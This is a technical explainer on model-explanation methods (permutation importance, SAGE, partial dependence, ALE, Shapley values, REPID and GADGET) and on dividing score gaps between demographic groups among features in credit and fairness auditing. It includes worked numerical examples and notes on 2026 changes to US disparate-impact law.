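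| | Effect on score | True effect on default rate | Mean absolute Shapley value | Permutation importance | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many inquiries | ±4 | ±1 | 4 | 8 | −8 |
| High card use | ±3 | ±2 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Late payment | ±2 | ±2.5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Inquiries move scores the most, but the model exaggerates their effect so much that they add (4 − 1)² = 9 to its squared error. If the model ignored them, they would add only 1, so their SAGE share is 1 − 9 = −8. Shuffling them raises their contribution to the error from 9 to 17, because many applicants then get a large adjustment based on someone else's inquiries. A positive permutation importance therefore doesn't show that a feature makes the model more accurate. The SAGE shares add up to 1, the model's total improvement over giving everyone the average score.

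The mean absolute Shapley value suits an auditor who wants to know what drives refusals, because credit inquiries cause refusals whether or not they predict default. SAGE is more useful to a developer deciding which features to keep. In 2014, Art Owen proposed using the Shapley formula to divide the variance of the scores among the features, but Nair and colleagues note that the computation required has limited the method's use.

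Interactions can also change the ranking. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_1$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. If the other features are unknown, learning $x_1$ does not change the expected score, so its average absolute effect is 0. If they are all known, learning $x_1$ changes the score by $3x_1x_2$, and the average absolute effect is 2.39. The Shapley value gives $x_1$ half of that change, which averages 1.20. Because $x_4$ interacts with nothing, its marginal figure is 2.33 in every case. So $x_1$ ranks above $x_4$ if the method counts the interaction in full, as permutation importance does, but below it under Shapley values.

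### The direction and shape of the effect

*Partial dependence*, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average score when the analyst sets one feature to the same value *z* for everybody and leaves the rest of each record alone:

$$\text{PD}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(z, x_{-j}^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $x_{-j}^{(k)}$ is person *k*'s record without feature *j*. Plotting this average against *z* gives the partial dependence curve. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve plots $f(z, x_{-j}^{(k)})$ against *z* for one person, so the partial dependence curve is the average of everyone's ICE curves.

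*Accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley and Zhu proposed, use only small changes to real records. If $z_0$ is the feature's lowest value, the curve is

$$\text{ALE}_j(z) = \int_{z_0}^{z} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_j}\,\middle|\, X_j = t\right]dt$$

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, describe how to estimate it. The method needs no derivatives, so it also works for decision trees:

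1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model with the feature at the top of the interval and again with it at the bottom, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to *z*.
5. Subtract the curve's average over the population, so that it is centred on zero.

The two kinds of curve differ when features are correlated. Suppose the score is $x_1x_2$, and the two features are uniform between 0 and 1 and always equal. For partial dependence, the analyst sets $x_1$ to *z* and averages over everyone's $x_2$, whose mean is ½, which gives the straight line

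$$\text{PD}_1(z) = \mathbb{E}[zX_2] = \frac{z}{2}$$

For ALE, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and people with $x_1 = t$ also have $x_2 = t$, so

$$\text{ALE}_1(z) = \int_0^z t\,dt = \frac{z^2}{2}$$

before centring. Both curves rise from 0 to ½, but they have different slopes. For someone with both features at 0.1, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the score by 0.1 times the increase. The ALE curve has that slope at 0.1, whereas the partial dependence curve has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, because it pairs a low $x_1$ with high values of $x_2$ that never accompany it.

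A person with both features equal to *t* scores $t^2$, which is also the sum of the two features' uncentred ALE curves. The partial dependence curves do not sum to the score. Centred and added to the average score of 1/3, they give $t - 1/6$, which is negative at $t = 0$, where the real score is 0. Marginal Shapley values happen to match the centred ALE curves here. The features are interchangeable, so they split $t^2 - 1/3$ equally and each gets $t^2/2 - 1/6$.

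Averaging the scores of real people whose $x_1$ is near *z* would give $z^2$, which credits $x_1$ with the effect of $x_2$ as well. ALE avoids this by comparing two scores for the same person. However, its curve adds up small changes measured on different people. Between 0.1 and 0.9 the curve rises by 0.40, while a person whose $x_1$ rose that far and whose $x_2$ stayed at 0.1 would gain only 0.08.

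### Shuffling and unfamiliar records

Shuffling a column creates impossible records, much as computing marginal Shapley values does. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that an analyst who shuffled pregnancy status would have the model make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They tested the consequences on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights from 0 to 1.5. All were independent except the first two, which had a correlation of 0.9.

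The correlated pair and the next three features have equal weights, so they should tie. Permutation importance produced this tie for linear models, for which it is proportional to the squared weight when features have the same spread. For random forests and neural networks trained on the same 2,000 records, it ranked the pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When the two features in the pair were independent, it ranked the features correctly for all three types of model.

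Hooker and Mentch traced the problem to extrapolation with a simpler simulation, in which the outcome depended on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$, and the two were highly correlated. The training data had almost nobody with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. For such a record, some trees in a random forest based their predictions on people with high values of both features, and others on people with low values of both. Shuffling $x_2$ creates many such records, so the predictions change and an irrelevant feature looks important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions far from the data varied much more from one training sample to another than predictions near it.

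The remedies take extra work, as Hooker and Mentch point out in the 2021 version of their paper, written with Zhou. An analyst can drop the feature and retrain the model, shuffle the feature and then retrain, or draw its new values from a distribution that depends on the other features. In the ten-feature simulation, these methods agreed and ranked the correlated pair below the three features of equal weight, because each member of the pair can partly replace the other. At the extreme, two identical features would each get zero importance, even if removing both would make the model useless. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest also removing features in pairs.

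In real data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under a shuffling method and low under a method that retrains the model. The data also include perceived temperature, so the low rank may only mean that the retrained model could use perceived temperature instead.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test with a different shuffling method. They converted the features to a normal scale, predicted each one from the others, and shuffled only the part that the prediction missed. They define a feature's correct importance as what it contributes beyond all the others. By this standard, a correlation of 0.9 between two features reduces each one's importance from 0.167 to 0.033. With ordinary shuffling, the estimates stayed near 0.167 for linear models and neural networks, and rose for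 random forests. With the new method, they were close to 0.033 for linear models and neural networks, and more variable for random forests.

The 0.167 is the right answer if you want to know how strongly the outcome responds to the feature itself, though Borgonovo and colleagues treat it as an error. The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values involves the same disagreement. The random forest's increase, however, is wrong by either standard.

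Their analysis of 506 records of Boston house values shows how large the distortion can be. They fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values was only 84. The careful shuffle raised the error by 0.72. Shapley values were also distorted. For one record with a predicted value of $6,000, the property tax rate had a SHAP value of +$448,000, and the calculation included a prediction of about minus $1 million. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, probably because it cannot predict values outside the range of its training outcomes.

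### When an average hides opposite effects

Partial dependence can mislead even when features are independent. Suppose opening another card account raises the score by 5 percentage points for applicants with short credit histories and lowers it by 5 points for those with long ones. If the two groups are the same size, the partial dependence curve is flat, and so is the ALE curve. The ICE curves slope up for half the applicants and down for the other half. If half of each group has the extra account, the feature's mean absolute Shapley value is 1.25 points. A reviewer who sees a flat curve for a feature with substantial importance should therefore look at the ICE curves.

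To check whether a feature affects women's and men's scores differently, an auditor can average the ICE curves separately for each group. This works even when sex is not an input, because the groups may differ in other features that change the effect. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues give the example of marital status raising men's acceptance rate and lowering women's. Average scores can still differ when the curves are parallel, because women and men may have different values of the feature.

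Group curves only reveal differences between the groups that an auditor thinks to compare. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) searches for the groups automatically. It first subtracts each ICE curve's average, so that only differences in shape remain. It then tries every way of splitting the population in two on another feature, such as age above or below 30, and chooses the split that leaves the curves in each part closest to that part's average curve. It repeats this within each part until further splits barely reduce the spread of the curves. *REPID* measures how strongly a feature interacts with the feature of interest by the share of the original spread that splits on that feature remove.

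In a test of REPID on 500 simulated records with six features, the effect of one feature depended strongly on a second and less strongly on a third. REPID split on the second feature first, which removed 83.5% of the spread, and then on the third, which removed another 14%. It did not split on the three features that did not interact.

The separation was less complete on real data. In a random forest trained on records of 891 *Titanic* passengers, the average predicted chance of survival fell with age until about 20 and then levelled off. After REPID's splits, the predicted chance fell sharply with age for men in the middle and lower classes, but was good at any age for women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class. The splits removed 64% of the spread, so considerable variation remained within the final groups.

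### Testing the splits

REPID examines one feature at a time and uses only partial dependence. The later method GADGET finds groups that suit several features at once, and can also use ALE or Shapley values. Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET 30 times on 1,000 simulated records, in which one feature raised the outcome for half of the population and lowered it for the other half, depending on the sign of a second feature. When the correlation between the two features was 0.7 or less, every version of GADGET split on the correct feature first. At 0.9, with a neural network, the ALE version still did so every time, compared with 97% of the time for Shapley values and 70% for partial dependence. With a simpler model that already had the right form, all three versions were almost perfect, which suggests that the errors came from the network's behaviour on unfamiliar records.

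Shapley values have a different weakness when an effect depends on several features together. They give each feature half of a two-way interaction and a third of a three-way one, so an interaction among more features shows up more weakly in each feature's values. In a simulation with a boosted-tree model, GADGET found the second level of splits in only 10% of runs when it used Shapley values calculated once for the whole population. Recalculating them within each group raised this to 87%, close to the 90% for partial dependence and 93% for ALE, but recalculation can be slow.

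Correlation can also lead GADGET to split on a feature that merely resembles the one that matters. To prevent this, Herbinger and colleagues shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model many times, and record how much spread in the curves arises by chance. They then restrict GADGET to features whose spread exceeds nearly all of these chance results. In a test with a near-copy of an interacting feature, this check always excluded the copy, while GADGET without the check sometimes split on it.

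They also applied GADGET to data on 3,373 defendants with COMPAS scores, using a model they had trained to predict whether COMPAS rated each person's risk of violent reoffending as high or low. On average, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for black defendants than for white ones, and for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the spread. The differences by race and sex were small for older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many, but larger for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few.

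Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that results in more severe predictions for some defendants. The larger differences in two of the groups may also have a more ordinary cause. In those two groups, age and prior crimes push predicted risk in opposite directions, so the predictions are probably nearer the middle of the scale, where any other feature has more room to change them. Either way, an auditor who looked only at the average would underestimate how much race and sex affect the predictions for these defendants. The results describe the researchers' model, not COMPAS.

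GRANITE, the 2026 follow-up, looks for groups in which different explanation methods agree. In the earlier example with $3x_1x_2$, splitting on $x_2$ leaves one group in which the effect of $x_1$ is $3x_1$ and another in which it is $-3x_1$. No interaction remains within either group, so the result no longer depends on how much of it a method counts. A different kind of split can reduce the disagreement between marginal and conditional values. In the same example, $x_4$ depends on $x_3$, and the two versions give the same effect for $x_4$ among people with the same value of $x_3$.

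All of these methods work best when a few clear divisions account for most of the differences. A boosted-tree credit model may contain many small interactions, and separating them all could produce more groups than a reviewer can examine, with too few people in each for a reliable curve. The search also favours splits that most reduce the overall spread, so GADGET split the COMPAS data by age and prior crimes, although race and sex were also available. An auditor concerned about a protected group should therefore draw that group's curves directly, even after an automatic search.

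## Dividing a gap between two groups among the features

What a lender should do about a gap in average scores depends on its cause, which the size of the gap does not show. If women score higher on default risk because the records understate their incomes, the lender should correct the records. If the cause is accurate counts of late payments, the lender has to decide whether it needs that feature or could predict default as well without it. Dividing the gap among the features shows an auditor where to look.

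### Gaps in American law

American law gives lenders and their critics another reason to find the features responsible for a gap. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and lacks an adequate justification. Regulation B long applied this doctrine to credit as the *effects test*. The old wording, quoted by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect if it met a legitimate business need that the creditor could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. Dividing the gap shows which features the lender would have to justify and where to look for an alternative.

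A CFPB rule published on 22 April 2026 removed the effects test from 21 July. The CFPB's main reason was the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. NCLC objects that regulators had read the Act the other way for 50 years. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, including the use of neutral criteria as proxies if the creditor designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". Dividing a gap among features can show that a proxy produces it, but not what the lender intended.

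At least two lawsuits aim to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the League and the association.

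People can still bring disparate-impact claims under other laws. For mortgages and other loans secured by homes, they can use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. The law firm Venable points out in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that private plaintiffs can also try to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, although no federal appeals court seems to have clearly decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still allows them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

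Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such cases. The Federal Trade Commission announced on 7 August 2026 that it would no longer bring them. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* describes a proposal, then pending, to remove the disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act.

Many states have their own laws, and NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong ones. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September in which they promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields.

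New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. The association complains that challengers can rely on national or state population figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Using those figures could change both the gap and each feature's share of it, because the shares depend on how the two groups differ in the population examined.

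Venable expects some lenders outside housing to test less for disparities, partly to avoid producing analyses that opponents could use in court. But it advises against a wholesale retreat, given the state laws and because federal policy could change again.

### Two methods with the same result

Lundberg's article in the SHAP documentation starts from ordinary attributions of individual scores:

1. Attribute every person's score to the features, using the same reference for everyone.
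2. Average each feature's share within each group.
3. Subtract one group's average from the other's.

For groups A and B, feature *i*'s share of the gap is

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X) \mid B] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X) \mid A]$$

where $\phi_i(X)$ is the feature's share of one person's score. Each person's shares add up to that person's score minus the reference score. The reference score is the same for everyone and cancels in the subtraction, so the $\Delta_i$ add up to the gap. This would fail if the auditor compared women with the average woman and men with the average man. Each group's total would then average zero, and the gap would disappear.

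Begley and colleagues instead make the gap itself the value function. If $v_x(S)$ is the expected score of person *x* when only the features in *S* are known, the expected gap is

$$V(S) = \mathbb{E}[v_X(S) \mid B] - \mathbb{E}[v_X(S) \mid A]$$

When no features are known, everyone has the same expected score, so $V(\varnothing) = 0$, and when all are known, *V* is the whole gap. Begley and colleagues obtain this by dividing each score in one group by that group's share of the population, doing the same in the other group with a minus sign, and averaging over everyone. A person keeps the sign of their real group even when the calculation replaces the entry for sex in their record.

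The two methods give the same shares if they use the same $v_x$. The Shapley formula multiplies each change in the value function by a weight $w_S$ that is the same for every person, so it makes no difference whether the analyst averages over people before or after applying it:

$$\sum_S w_S\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_S w_S\bigl(v_X(S \cup \{i\}) - v_X(S)\bigr) \Bigm| B\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_S w_S\bigl(v_X(S \cup \{i\}) - v_X(S)\bigr) \Bigm| A\Bigr]$$

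The bracketed sums on the right are $\phi_i(X)$, so the right-hand side is $\Delta_i$. An auditor who already has everyone's Shapley values can therefore divide the gap by subtraction, without running the model again.

The proof applies only to measures that are a difference between two averages. The 80% rule uses a ratio of selection rates, which can serve as a value function but does not equal any difference between average attributions. Analysts who want to divide this ratio among the features therefore need the second method.

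### A gap with offsetting parts

Suppose a model gives 2*L* + *U* points, where *L* is 1 for a recent late payment and *U* is 1 for high card use. Because the model is linear, a person's marginal Shapley share for a feature is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the population average. When the auditor averages these shares within each group and subtracts one group's result from the other's, the population average cancels. The feature's share of the gap is therefore its coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature.

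| | Group A | Group B | Difference, B − A | Points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-payment rate | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 2 | +0.4 |
| High-use rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Average score | 0.9 | 1.1 | | | **+0.2** |

Late payments account for twice the gap, and card use offsets half of their effect. If the lender dropped the late-payment term and changed nothing else, the gap would reverse, with group B scoring 0.2 lower. Percentages describe such results badly, because late payments would account for 200% of this gap, and for a much larger percentage if the two effects nearly cancelled.

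Economists have long divided wage gaps in a similar way, using a method that Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973. An *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition* fits a linear regression for each group, with intercepts $\alpha$ and coefficients $\beta$, and splits the difference in average outcomes into two parts:

$$\bar y_B - \bar y_A = \underbrace{\sum_i \beta_{A,i}(\bar x_{B,i} - \bar x_{A,i})}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_B - \alpha_A) + \sum_i (\beta_{B,i} - \beta_{A,i})\,\bar x_{B,i}}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

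The explained part comes from differences in the groups' features, and the unexplained part comes from differences in how those features relate to the outcome. A linear scoring model applies one formula to both groups, so the unexplained part of a gap in its scores is zero. Each feature's term in the explained part is its marginal Shapley share, here +0.4 and −0.2.

The two approaches give different information when the economist's method is applied to real outcomes. Suppose borrowers' actual losses, measured in the same points, average 2*L* + *U* in group A but *L* + *U* in group B, where a late payment predicts a smaller loss. Group B's losses then average 0.7 and group A's 0.9, a gap of −0.2. With group A's coefficients, the explained part is +0.2 and the unexplained part is −0.4. The lender's model scores group B 0.2 points higher than group A on average, although group B's losses are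 0.2 points lower. The Shapley shares of the score gap do not reveal this error, because they describe only the model.

Oaxaca–Blinder results also depend on which group's coefficients and averages are used in each sum. Using group B's coefficients in the first sum and group A's averages in the second would make the explained part of the loss gap 0 and the unexplained part −0.2. An explained difference is also not necessarily justified. For example, a difference in late payments counts as explained even if it arose because one group had to pay higher interest rates in the past.

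### From scores to decisions

The gap between groups in a lender's decisions can differ from the gap in its scores, and different features can be responsible for it. To divide a gap in refusal rates, the analyst attributes the decision (1 for refused, 0 for approved) and then subtracts group averages as before. The table shows the results for the 2*L* + *U* model with three possible cutoffs. The calculation assumes that the groups are the same size, that late payments and card use are independent within each group, and that the reference is the whole population.

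| | Group A | Group B | Gap, B − A | Late payments | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, in points | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Refused, if the lender refuses at 1 point or more | 60% | 58% | −2 | +12 | −14 |
| Refused, at 2 points or more | 20% | 40% | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Refused, at 3 points | 10% | 12% | +2 | +8 | −6 |

The last three columns are for refusal rates, in percentage points. With a cutoff of 2, the lender refuses everyone with a late payment and nobody else, so card use has no share of the gap. The approval rates are 80% and 60%, a ratio of 0.75, which would fail the 80% rule. With a cutoff of 1, the lender refuses group B slightly less often, even though its average score is higher.

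A cutoff also makes the features interact, so the division of the gap depends on the reference. With a cutoff of 3 points, the lender refuses only people with both problems. If the reference were a single applicant with neither problem, each refusal would be half due to late payments and half due to card use. The 2-point gap would then divide into +1 for each feature, and card use would appear to add to the gap instead of reducing it.

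Begley and colleagues attribute predicted probabilities, so the features' shares add up to the difference between the groups' average probabilities. That difference equals the gap in decisions only if the lender makes each decision at random with the predicted probability. Lundberg attributes log odds, which can give a different answer. For example, if everyone in one group has log odds of −2 and the other group is split equally between −4 and 0, the groups have the same average log odds, but their predicted probabilities average 12% and 26%.

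### Comparing people with the same outcome

Demographic parity compares all members of the two groups, whereas equalised odds compares only those who had the same outcome. For a gap in true positive rates, the analyst averages the attributions for refusal over the people in each group who defaulted, then does the same subtraction as before. For false positive rates, the analyst uses people who repaid. Begley and colleagues make the equivalent change to their weights, dividing by the group's share among people with the outcome instead of its share of the population. Neither approach requires a new attribution method, but both need the true outcomes, which lenders lack for the people they refused.

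Restricting the comparison can reverse a gap. In the 2*L* + *U* example, suppose 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default, with these rates of late payments and high card use:

| | Late payments, A | Late payments, B | High use, A | High use, B | Share for late payments | Share for card use | Score gap, B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 | +0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
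| Would repay | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Everyone | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Among people with the same outcome, group B has slightly lower scores. Its overall average is higher only because more of its members would default, and people who would default score higher in both groups. Half of the late-payment share in the bottom row comes from this difference in default rates. (Equal average scores within each outcome would still not guarantee equalised odds, which also depends on how many people fall on each side of the cutoff.)

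Begley and colleagues extend the method to *conditional demographic parity*. For this measure, the auditor must first decide which features are fair grounds for different treatment, and then compare people who match on them. A lender might, for example, compare only applicants who asked for the same type of loan.

### Correlated features

The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values also affects how a gap is divided. In an earlier example, the score was $x_1$ (late payments), and $x_2$ (card use) was not an input but had a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$. The marginal shares were $x_1$ for late payments and 0 for card use, while the conditional shares were $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ for late payments and $0.4x_2$ for card use. Suppose that group B's average is higher than group A's by 0.8 for $x_1$ and by 1.0 for $x_2$.

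| | Late payments | Card use | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional | 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both divisions sum to the same gap, so the total cannot show which is appropriate. An auditor who wants to know which of the lender's criteria produced the gap needs the marginal version. The conditional version assigns half of the gap to card use, but the model never used that feature, so dropping it would not reduce the gap. The conditional shares do show that card use carries information about the features behind the gap.

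Conditional shares become even harder to interpret if the analyst lists group membership as a feature. Once group membership is included in the calculation, the expected gap between the groups is already the full gap, so features added later get no credit. If late payments and group membership were the only two features listed, each would get half of the 0.8 gap, or 0.4, although the model does not use group membership. The analyst would get the same split for any other model based only on late payments, and so cannot learn anything about how this model works from the group's share.

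### Simulated lenders with known errors

Lundberg tested the method on seven versions of the simulated loan data described at the start, in which true defaults are unrelated to sex. Four hidden factors, including income stability and spending restraint, determine each applicant's quality, and the lowest-quality 40% default. Most versions contain an error in women's records.

| | Change to the data or model | Women's average predicted risk | Features responsible |
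|---|---|---|---|
| A | No errors | Same as men's | None |
| B | Women's reported income too low, by up to $30,000 | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Up to two of each woman's late payments missing | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Recorded default rate 30% for women, 40% for men | Same | None |
| E | As D, plus the "brand X" purchase score as an input | Lower | Brand X score |
| F | As E, and women's job histories too short | No measurable difference | Job history (raises risk) and brand X score (lowers it) |
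| G | As F, plus sex as an input | Lower | Job history (raises risk) and sex (lowers it) |

Scenario F is the best argument for dividing a gap even when the total is near zero. The two errors cancel on average, so a test of the total would not detect them, but they do not cancel for every woman. As Lundberg points out, women who have not shopped at brand X are still harmed by the error in job histories and get no offsetting benefit from the other error.

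The method identified the faulty feature in every scenario with an error in one feature, partly because the model was simple. Each of its decision trees had only one test, so the features could not interact, and each feature's share of the gap depended only on its own values. In a model with interactions, the method would attribute some of the effect of one feature's error to other features.

In scenario B, Lundberg knows that the income records are wrong. If women really earned less, reported income would still account for the gap, and the lender could not tell the two cases apart from the shares alone. The remedies would differ, because correcting a recording error makes the model more accurate and narrows the gap, while a real difference in income leaves the lender with a harder choice.

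In scenario F, the brand X score accounts for part of the gap only because it is a proxy for sex. In scenario G, Lundberg added sex as an input to try to separate errors in the features from errors in the recorded defaults. The brand X score's whole share of the gap moved to sex, while job history's share stayed the same. Lundberg concludes that the brand X score's share was due to errors in the recorded defaults and job history's share to errors in the feature itself. The model with sex is only a diagnostic tool, and its total gap is larger than that of the model without sex.

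The test is useful, but the share for sex can have causes other than missing defaults. Suppose that each year in a job lowers risk by 0.1, that women's recorded job histories are all one year too short, and that the default records are correct. A model that doesn't use sex would overestimate women's risk by nearly 0.1. A model that does would estimate a woman's risk as 0.1 lower than that of a man with the same recorded history. Job history would then have a share of +0.1 and sex a share of −0.1. The share for sex in scenario G probably includes such a correction. A real difference in default rates between women and men could also produce such a share, and only the design of the simulation rules that out.

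### Marital status and the gap in predicted incomes

The correct shares are not known for real data, but an auditor can change the model and see how the computed shares change. When Begley and colleagues removed a neural network's direct use of sex in the census experiment described at the start, the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The share attributed to sex shifted to marital status and relationship, and accuracy did not change.

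Begley and colleagues argue that their explanations resist manipulation because the shares must add up to the gap, so a developer cannot reduce the total without making the model more equal. This is true of the total, but anyone can measure the total without an attribution method. The reason to use the method is to get the individual shares, and these moved from one feature to another while the model's predictions hardly changed.

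They also compare each feature's share of the gap with its share of the model's accuracy. In the original model, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major contributor to the gap. A feature that contributed to the gap but not to accuracy would be easy to drop, but dropping marital status involves a trade-off between accuracy and a smaller gap. American lenders do not have this choice, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by marital status as well as by sex.

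The same method can show how a correction works. Begley and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained a second network whose output, added to the original's, brings the predictions close to demographic parity. By additivity, each feature's share in the corrected model is its share in the original plus its share in the correction. In the corrected model, the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly cancelled the remaining effects of marital status and several other features. The model had become more equal partly by using sex to offset other features, which can be seen from the shares but not from the total gap. A lender that did this would be treating applicants differently because of their sex, which the Act forbids.

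The correction reduced accuracy only slightly. The best corrected model with a gap of at most 0.1 was 84.7% accurate, and the best with a gap of at most 0.01 was 83.0% accurate.

### Randomising one feature at a time

In 2016, Datta and colleagues had already measured how features influence a gap, as part of a framework called *Quantitative Input Influence*. They start from the size of the difference between two groups' rates of positive classification:

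$$Q = \bigl|P(\text{positive} \mid B) - P(\text{positive} \mid A)\bigr|$$

They then randomise one feature, as in their test of individual classifications, and recalculate *Q*. The feature's influence is the original *Q* minus the new one, so a feature that widens the gap has a positive influence. They defined *Q* as a difference because the ratio in the 80% rule becomes unstable when few people receive a positive classification.

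In a model of census incomes, randomising marital status reduced the gap between the sexes by 0.09 and randomising sex reduced it by 0.07, but randomising relationship increased it by 0.09. Marital status and relationship overlap heavily, so randomising only one creates records such as never-married husbands. The figures may partly reflect how the model handles these records.

Datta and colleagues also trained a model to predict arrests from survey data on young Americans. Randomising drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so the model's use of this feature had made its predictions more equal, even though drug history was correlated with race. An auditor who removed every feature correlated with race would have widened the gap.

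Publishing such results for small groups can reveal information about individuals, so Datta and colleagues considered adding random noise. They treated a measure as useless if the noise exceeded 0.005. The noise almost never exceeded this limit for racial groups with more than 1,000 people in the census data. It did so 8% of the time for a group of 311 people and 13% of the time for a group of 271.

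Measuring influence only by the size of the gap can hide an important feature. In the 2*L* + *U* example, with average scores in place of classification rates, randomising late payments changes the gap from +0.2 to −0.2. Its size stays the same, so late payments get an influence of zero, although their Shapley share is +0.4. Randomising card use increases the gap to 0.4, so card use gets an influence of −0.2. If the analyst keeps the sign of the gap, the influences are +0.4 and −0.2, the same as the Shapley shares.

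That agreement holds because the model is linear. When features interact, the effects of randomising them one at a time generally do not add up to the gap. In Datta and colleagues' framework, an analyst can also randomise sets of features and average the effects with the Shapley formula. For a signed gap, this gives exactly the same marginal shares as Lundberg's subtraction. However, Datta and colleagues randomised only one feature at a time in their experiments on group gaps.

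## Disparities beyond the average, in subgroups and with statistical tests

Two groups can have the same average score and still fare very differently once the lender applies a cutoff. For example, the model 2*L* + *U* gives two points for a recent late payment (*L*) and one for high card use (*U*). In group A, half of the applicants have only a late payment and half have only high card use. In group B, half have both problems and half have neither.

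| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Late-payment rate | 50% | 50% |
| High-use rate | 50% | 50% |
| Scores, equally common | 1 and 2 | 0 and 3 |
| Average score | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refused, if the lender refuses at 1 point or more | 100% | 50% |
| Refused, at 2 points or more | 50% | 50% |
| Refused, at 3 points | 0% | 50% |

Attributing the gap in average scores to the two features gives zero for each, because each problem is equally common in both groups. That result would give an auditor no reason to look further. Yet a lender that refuses at 3 points turns down half of group B and nobody in group A, because the two problems always occur together in group B and never in group A.

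### Comparing whole distributions

An auditor who knows the cutoff can attribute refusals instead of scores. But lenders usually review a model for fairness before anyone has set a cutoff, according to Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*. They worked at the American lender Discover, and they compare the groups' whole distributions of scores, using the *Wasserstein distance*. To calculate it, the analyst lines up each group from the lowest score to the highest, compares people at the same relative rank, and averages the sizes of the differences:

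$$W = \int_0^1 \bigl|Q_B(p) - Q_A(p)\bigr|\,dp = \int \bigl|R_B(t) - R_A(t)\bigr|\,dt$$

Here $Q_A(p)$ is the score at rank *p* in group A, where *p* runs from 0 to 1, and $R_A(t)$ is the share of group A that the lender would refuse with a cutoff of *t*. In the example, the lower half of one group scores 1 and the upper half scores 2, while the halves of the other group score 0 and 3. The scores therefore differ by 1 at every rank, and *W* = 1. The second integral adds up the gaps in refusal rates over all possible cutoffs. The gap is 50 percentage points for cutoffs between 0 and 1, zero between 1 and 2, and 50 points between 2 and 3, so this integral is also 1.

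Miroshnikov and colleagues then split the distance into two parts, one from the ranks at which the protected group does worse and one from the ranks at which it does better. If B is the protected group, each part is 0.5. They prove that the first part minus the second always equals the gap in average scores, which is zero here.

An analyst can measure one feature's role by calculating the distance between the two groups' distributions of that feature's Shapley values. These distances generally do not add up to the distance between the groups' score distributions. In the example, both features' distances are zero. In a simulation with five features and a boosted-tree model, the features' distances added up to 0.316, about twice the distance of 0.153 between the score distributions. In another simulated example, one feature varied more in the first group and the other varied more in the second,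 and the two differences cancelled completely in the score.

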